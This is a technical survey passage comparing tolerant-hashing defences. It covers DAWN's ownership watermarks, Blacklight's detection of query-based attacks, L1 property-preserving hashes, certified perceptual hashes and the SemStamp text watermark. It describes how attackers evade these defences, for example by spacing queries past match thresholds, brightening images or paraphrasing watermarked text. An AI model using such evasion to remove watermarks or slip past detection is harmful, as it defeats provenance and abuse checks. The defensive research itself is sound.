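Masking and binning depends on two settings that never need to change, but the embedding depends on the network's weights, which change whenever the owner updates the network. Even a short round of further training moves some activations across their medians, which gives those images new hashes. If the API then labels a stored query differently, a client who kept the old answers can compare them with the new ones without sending any altered images. The owner can avoid this by keeping the old network just to compute the mapping, but must then run two networks for each query.

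The proof of ownership also requires the frozen network. In the version of DAWN that *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* analyses, the owner computes each false label from the key and the mapped input, then commits to the model, the inputs and both sets of labels with a timestamp. The formula for the judge's check hashes the unmapped input, so it matches the owner's computation only when M is the identity. With an embedding, the judge would have to run the committed model up to its middle layer, compare the activations with the medians, and hash the resulting bits.

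The commitment should include the medians as well as the key. Otherwise, the owner could later move one median past the activation of a chosen input, flipping that input's bit and giving it a new false label. The owner could repeat this until the label matched what an innocent competitor's model returns for that input.

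## Other systems that compare or decide by tolerant hashes

Using an embedding hides the bin edges from a thief, but the whole hash still changes if one activation crosses its median. All the mappings so far have this weakness, because each reduces an image to one value and the decision depends on a keyed hash of that value. Systems built for other purposes also have to recognise slightly changed inputs. Some keep a record of earlier inputs and compare new ones with it, and others move an input away from a bin edge before anyone else sees it.

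### Blacklight: many small hashes and a count

An attacker who can only send queries to a classifier usually tries to make it mislabel a photograph by sending thousands of slight variants and adjusting each one based on earlier answers. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that detects such attackers by looking for nearly identical queries. A thief who tests DAWN's watermarks with near copies of an input produces a similar pattern of queries.

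Blacklight rounds every colour value into bins, 50 levels wide by default, and flattens the image into one long line of numbers. It then slides a window along the line one number at a time. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 numbers, so a 20-number window gives 3,053 overlapping windows. The system hashes each window with SHA-3 and a secret random string called a salt, and keeps the 50 largest hashes as the image's fingerprint. If a new query shares more than 25 of its 50 hashes with any stored fingerprint, Blacklight flags it as part of an attack.

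Each window's hash is as brittle as DAWN's, but a number belongs to at most 20 of the 3,053 windows. One changed bin therefore leaves more than 99% of the hashes unchanged, and the fingerprint usually loses one hash or none. It loses more as more bins change, but the decision stays the same until about half the fingerprint is lost.

Li and colleagues derive limits on the chance of a flag from the number of windows that a change breaks. The upper limit treats the 50 hashes as a random draw from all 3,053 and asks how often more than 25 of them come from unbroken windows. In their tests on CIFAR-10, the measured rate stayed close to it. The formula gives these values:

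| Share of windows broken | Chance of a flag, at most |
|---|---|
| 25% | 99.99% |
| 40% | 90% |
| 50% | 44% |
| 60% | 6% |
| 75% | under 0.01% |

A single hash of the whole rounded image would fail to match in every row of this table.

How many windows break depends on where the changes fall. If an attacker pushes 153 consecutive numbers, about a row and a half of the picture, into other bins, 172 windows break, or 6%. Spreading the same number of changes evenly, one in every 20 numbers, breaks every window.

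Blacklight therefore also has trouble with changes to the whole picture. A later design adds a secret random offset to each number before rounding, much like the offsets for averages described earlier. The sum wraps around at 255, which leaves a narrow sixth bin, so brightening a photograph by one level moves about 6 numbers in 255 into another bin. A window of 20 numbers then stays unchanged after rounding 62% of the time, and Blacklight would flag the copy roughly nine times in ten. After brightening by two levels, only 38% of windows stay unchanged and a flag is rare. The count therefore lets Blacklight tolerate this kind of change only up to about one level.

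The attacks that Blacklight was built for make much smaller changes between some of their queries. It was tested against eight attacks on four image classifiers, from MNIST to ImageNet, with up to 100,000 queries allowed per attempt. Blacklight detected every attempt, usually after answering between 2 and 8 queries. It flagged at least 96% of the queries in seven of the attacks. The eighth starts from an unrelated picture and approaches its target slowly, and about a third of its queries went undetected on the three smaller datasets. When the service refused every flagged query, no attack succeeded.

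False alarms were rare. At the threshold of 25, they affected under 0.1% of test images in all four tasks and 0.37% of a million ImageNet photographs sent one after another. The rate was 1.74% on 554,000 frames from videos of faces, where neighbouring frames are alike. An ordinary perceptual hash, which gives similar pictures similar hashes, raised false alarms on 67% of the same kind of material. Wider bins improved detection up to a width of about 50 levels and made little difference beyond that, while widths near 100 began to cause noticeable numbers of false alarms.

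#### Using the count for a marking decision

An API could use such fingerprints for DAWN's purpose. If a new query matched an earlier one, the API would give it the earlier query's decision, and otherwise it would hash the image as usual. A false match would do little harm to DAWN, since the image would get another image's decision, which is "unmarked" 99.6% of the time. Li and colleagues considered a related idea, answering flagged queries with misleading outputs, but preferred to refuse those queries, partly because crafting misleading answers takes more computation and record-keeping.

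The fingerprints also make past queries much easier to search. Similar images share some hashes exactly, so the API can look up each of an image's 50 hashes in an ordinary hash table and find the earlier query with the most matches. With a million stored fingerprints, Blacklight took 4 to 8 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 photograph on a desktop processor, and this time did not grow as more fingerprints were stored.

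A fingerprint takes 1.6 kilobytes, so storing fingerprints for the 25.6 billion queries of a million clients would take about 41 terabytes, compared with 1.3 terabytes for 49 one-byte averages per query. Blacklight avoids this by clearing its records every day or two, but DAWN's owner cannot do the same, because a thief could send an image and then its near copy three days later.

Counting shared hashes still leaves a cutoff. A copy counts as a repeat only if it shares at least 26 hashes with a recorded query, so two copies near that limit can get different decisions. But the cutoff is some distance from every recorded image, whereas an average can start right beside the edge of its bin.

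Later attacks exploited that distance. In 2023 Feng and others designed attacks that adapt to Blacklight and similar defences that remember queries. The attacker first uses the system's reactions to learn how different two queries must be to avoid a match, then spaces the remaining queries accordingly. Attacks that had almost never succeeded against these defences then succeeded almost every time. Blacklight's earlier good results are therefore weak evidence of how well it works against an attacker who understands it.

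DAWN would not refuse a matching image, so the thief would get a fainter signal. He would notice a match only if he recognised the earlier image's label as false and the copy got the same label, and DAWN gives false labels to only about one image in 235. But he may not need the signal if brightening a picture by two levels is usually enough to avoid a match.

### A hash that never misses a close pair

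*Property-Preserving Hashing for ℓ1-Distance Predicates* (Asghar, Zhang and Kaafar, 2025) describes a hash that detects every sufficiently close copy, whereas Blacklight can miss some, at a rate its designers can estimate. A property-preserving hash comes with a test that checks a fixed property of two inputs using only their hashes. Here the test checks whether two images differ by less than a threshold in L1 distance. It measures the total brightening and the total darkening separately, and both have to stay below a limit.

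The construction turns an image into a polynomial. Each pixel gets its own random number a, and all arithmetic is modulo a prime just above the number of pixels, 787 for a 28-by-28 image. For each pixel, the polynomial contains the factor (1 − az) as many times as the pixel's grey level. The hash is the first t + 1 coefficients of the polynomial, where t is the sum of the limits on brightening and darkening.

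Take two images with four pixels each, (2, 1, 0, 4) and (3, 0, 1, 4). Dividing the second polynomial by the first cancels every factor they share and leaves

(1 − a₁z)(1 − a₃z) / (1 − a₂z).

The numerator has two factors because two pixels are one level brighter in the second image, and the denominator has one because one pixel is one level darker. If these counts are within the limits, a computer can recover them from the shortened polynomials without knowing which pixels changed. It uses the extended Euclidean algorithm, a standard method for finding common divisors.

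#### What the guarantee covers

Asghar and colleagues prove that if two images are within the limits, the test always classifies them as close, whatever random numbers it uses. So even an attacker who knows all of those numbers and chooses both images cannot find a close pair that the test misses. This guarantee is much stronger than the one from secret bin offsets. That one assumes that the thief picks the change first, and it fails once he has located the bin edges.

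The evidence on the opposite error, in which the test calls two distant images close, is weaker. At the setting they use for 28-by-28 images, they estimate its probability as 787^−3, about one in 490 million, for images chosen without regard to the hash. This estimate rests on a heuristic argument and simulations with small images. They don't rule out that an attacker who knows the random numbers could construct such a pair, but they give reasons to think this would take a great deal of computation.

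#### Size and speed

The hash grows in proportion to the threshold t, at about 9.6 bits per coefficient for a 28-by-28 image. With t = 78, the hash is about 750 bits, or 12% of the image's 6,272 bits, but the test tolerates a total brightening of under 39 levels, and a single pixel often changes by more than that. The timed experiments use t = 2,007, which allows about 1,000 levels of total brightening and as many of darkening. This is enough to brighten every pixel by one level, a total of 784, but not by two. At this threshold the hash is about 19,300 bits, three times the size of the image.

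No choice of limits avoids this for a uniform change. To tolerate one level of brightening across the image, t must be above 784, but the hash is already larger than the image once t exceeds about 650. Tolerating four levels requires a hash almost five times as large as the image.

Some of this length is unavoidable because the hash must contain enough information to judge the image's distance from any other image. Asghar and colleagues prove lower limits on the hash's size. For a greyscale image of 128 by 128 pixels and t = 1,638, any such hash needs at least 7,881 bits, while theirs needs 22,932. A better construction could therefore shorten the hash by at most about two thirds at that setting.

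On a laptop processor, hashing a 28-by-28 image with t = 2,007 took 0.26 seconds, and testing one pair of hashes took 0.08 seconds. Test time grows with the square of t. Colour photographs of 224 by 224 pixels were cut into 1,000 blocks and each block was tested separately, which took about 13 seconds per pair.

The threshold for photographs is also a compromise. In a set of 9,459 photographs, no two counted as close at thresholds up to t = 325,000, which allows an average brightening of just over one grey level per colour value. Asghar and colleagues found this too low to stop some of the attacks they tried, because an attacker could exceed it and leave the picture looking much the same. At a threshold of 2,000,000, or about 6.6 levels on average, just under 2% of pairs counted as close, which they attribute to photographs that really are similar.

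#### Why each image gets no stable value

The hashes of two close images do not resemble each other. When Asghar and colleagues changed one random pixel by one level, an average of 2,004.4 of the 2,007 variable coefficients changed, compared with 2,004.5 for two unrelated images. Only the test, which uses both hashes, reveals that the images are close.

The scheme can give a perfect guarantee because image A can be close to image B, and B to image C, without A being close to C. For example, if A is 900 levels darker in total than the original image B, and C is 900 levels brighter, then with limits of about 1,000, A and C are each close to B but differ from each other by 1,800. The test can accept the first two pairs and reject the third without contradiction. A hash that gave close images the same value could not do this, because chains of close images would force every image to have the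 same value.

DAWN needs one value per image because the keyed hash must turn each query into a yes or a no. Feeding the polynomial's coefficients to HMAC would behave the same as hashing the raw pixels. The owner could store the hash of every past query and test each new query against them all, but similar images have unrelated hashes, so no index can narrow the search. At 0.08 seconds per test, checking one new query against 25.6 billion records would take one computer about 64 years.

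Property-preserving hashes let a server compare images that it is not allowed to see, such as passport photographs. A prediction API receives every image in full, so it doesn't need them. It could store the pixels and compute the L1 distance directly, in much less time and usually with less storage.

### Certified perceptual hashes

Online platforms use perceptual hashes, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, to find copies of known illegal or copyrighted pictures. Unlike SHA-256, these functions give similar pictures similar strings of bits, and the platform declares a match if few enough bits differ. As in Blacklight, a few changed bits don't prevent a match, and the evidence for one weakens gradually as more bits change. But an attacker can search for a slight change to the picture that flips enough bits to prevent a match. Other attacks alter a harmless picture until it matches a listed one.

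*CertPHash* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains neural networks to compute perceptual hashes that provably resist both attacks. The training limits how quickly the hash changes as the picture changes, and a verification program then computes how far a given picture can change before it might stop matching. Anyone with an existing hash would have to replace it to use this method.

Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Double Down on Defense*, keep the hash but change how the platform compares pictures. Their system, DualShield, adds Gaussian noise to both the stored reference picture and the new upload, hashes the noisy copies, and checks whether at most 20% of the bits differ. It repeats this 5,000 times and takes the majority answer, which is randomised smoothing applied to a match instead of a label. The certified L2 radius is again σ × Φ⁻¹(p), where p is now the lower confidence limit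 on the share of matches.

The certificate thus applies to the decision whether two pictures match. It treats the reference as fixed and covers only additive changes to the upload, with 99.9% confidence for each pair. Rotating or cropping a picture usually changes it by far more than the certified radius, so the certificate doesn't cover such edits. The bits of the hash may still change within the radius, as long as most noisy comparisons end in a match.

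#### What a radius of 0.3 means

Seven of the eight perceptual hashes have the same mean certified radius, 0.2993, and the eighth has 0.2987, on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1. With 5,000 noisy comparisons and σ = 0.1, the method can't certify a radius above 0.2993, because the confidence limit on p is only 0.9986 even when all the comparisons agree. The results therefore show that nearly every comparison ended in a match for all eight hashes, but not which hash is the most robust. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the maximum radius only to about 0.36.

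The certified radius is 76 grey levels, which covers a change of 76 levels to one colour value, or of one level to any 5,800 values. Sun and colleagues resize all pictures to 512 by 512 pixels, so each has 786,432 colour values. Brightening every value by one level gives an L2 change of 887, almost 12 times the radius.

The attacks tested needed changes much larger than the certified radius. Against the unprotected hashes, attackers with full knowledge of the system succeeded 98.6% of the time on average, with L2 changes of up to 40, 90 or 180 on the scale from 0 to 1. With DualShield, they succeeded 0.09% of the time at 40, 4.6% at 90 and 30.8% at 180. Even 40 is more than 130 times the certified radius. These results are for particular attacks, and a better attack might succeed with smaller changes, so the certificate is useful even though its radius is small.

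A certificate can mean little by itself. C-PDQ, one of the two CertPHash variants tested, has a certified radius of 0.2993 under DualShield, and none of the attacks succeeded against it. But at the threshold of 20% of bits, it also matched all 2,000 pairs of unrelated pictures tested. A hash that matches everything is perfectly stable, like a mapping M that sends every image to one value. The other CertPHash variant matched about 6% of unrelated pairs, and the remaining six hashes matched at most 0.3%.

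#### Moving the reference away from the edge

Noise alone gave a mean certified radius of 0.252 and cut the informed attackers' success rate only to 43.8%. For some pictures, even a light change to a copy left the vote nearly tied. DualShield therefore also changes each reference picture before it is published. It searches for a change of at most 16 grey levels per colour value that makes noisy and slightly altered copies match more reliably, without making unrelated pictures match. This hardening raised the mean radius to 0.299 and cut the success rate to 11.8%.

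Hardening has drawbacks. It left visible changes in texture for two of the four hashes that Sun and colleagues examined most closely. It also raised one hash's miss rate on cropped, rotated or otherwise edited copies from 0.5% to 23.6%. Each comparison requires thousands of runs of the hash, and because the noise is added before hashing, the platform has to keep either the reference picture itself or the hashes of many noisy copies.

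The platform can harden a reference image because it handles the image before any attacker does. An API with DAWN's problem lacks this advantage, because it first sees an image when a client sends it, and by then the client may already hold a copy on the other side of an edge.

### SemStamp: choosing a sentence away from the edge

SemStamp, a watermark for text written by language models, relies even more on this kind of control. Earlier text watermarks favoured certain words, so rewording a passage could remove the watermark. SemStamp uses the meaning of whole sentences, which a paraphrase should mostly preserve.

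A network is trained to convert a sentence and its paraphrases into similar vectors. Several random planes through the origin divide the vector space into cells, and a sentence's cell depends on which side of each plane its vector falls. This is a locality-sensitive hash with one bit per plane. The previous sentence's cell and a secret key determine which cells are allowed for the next sentence. The language model generates candidate sentences until one falls in an allowed cell.

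To detect the watermark, the owner counts how many sentences lie in allowed cells. Suppose a quarter of the cells are allowed and a text has 20 sentences. Ordinary text would have about 5 sentences in allowed cells, with a standard deviation of 1.9, so a count of 15 would be more than five standard deviations above average. A paraphrase that moves one sentence into another cell may make both that sentence and the next one fail the check, because the next sentence's allowed cells depend on it. This lowers the count only a little, so the watermark usually remains detectable, much as a Blacklight fingerprint survives the loss of a few hashes.

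SemStamp also rejects candidate sentences whose vectors lie close to a plane, even when their cell is allowed, because a light paraphrase could move them into another cell. The space of sentences still has edges, as the chain argument requires, but the watermarked sentences start some distance from them. SemStamp reports that in tests its watermark withstood paraphrasing better than the word-based scheme it was compared with. The tests don't guarantee that a watermark will survive, since nothing limits how far a paraphrase can move the vector.

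SemStamp hashes text that the system itself writes, so if a sentence falls too close to the edge between two hash values, the model can write another. DAWN hashes what a client sends, and a client who wants to remove marks will choose images near the edges on purpose. The API can only reject such an image by refusing the query, and it would have to refuse often.

The API also cannot nudge the received image towards the middle of its cell before hashing, because two copies that a client sends on opposite sides of an edge would move in opposite directions. Rounding already moves them this way when it replaces a value with its bin.

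Even if the API could resample, it would need many more tries than SemStamp. SemStamp has only a handful of planes to avoid, while an image with q = 4 and r = 2 has 49 averages, each with three bin edges to avoid. In the simple model with evenly spread averages, only 0.8% of images have every average at least four levels from an edge, so the API would have to draw about 125 images on average to find one.

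### The designs side by side

The table compares the four designs with averaging and binning. The memory entries are for a service that is meant to recognise altered copies of anything it has seen.

| Design | What the decision concerns | Memory needed | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging and binning, then a keyed hash | One image | The key and the two settings | A certificate for each image, computed from its smallest margin, which can be zero |
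| Blacklight | A new query and an earlier one | 1.6 kilobytes per past query | Limits on the chance of a match, given how many windows a change breaks |
| Property-preserving hash for L1 | A pair of images | One hash per past image, larger than the image at useful thresholds | A close pair always matches, even if the attacker knows the hash function |
| CertPHash and DualShield | A stored reference and a new picture | The reference's hash for CertPHash, the reference itself or many noisy hashes for DualShield | No L2 change to the new picture below the certified radius can undo the match |
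| SemStamp | One sentence, given the sentence before it | The key | None against a chosen paraphrase, though every sentence starts with a margin |
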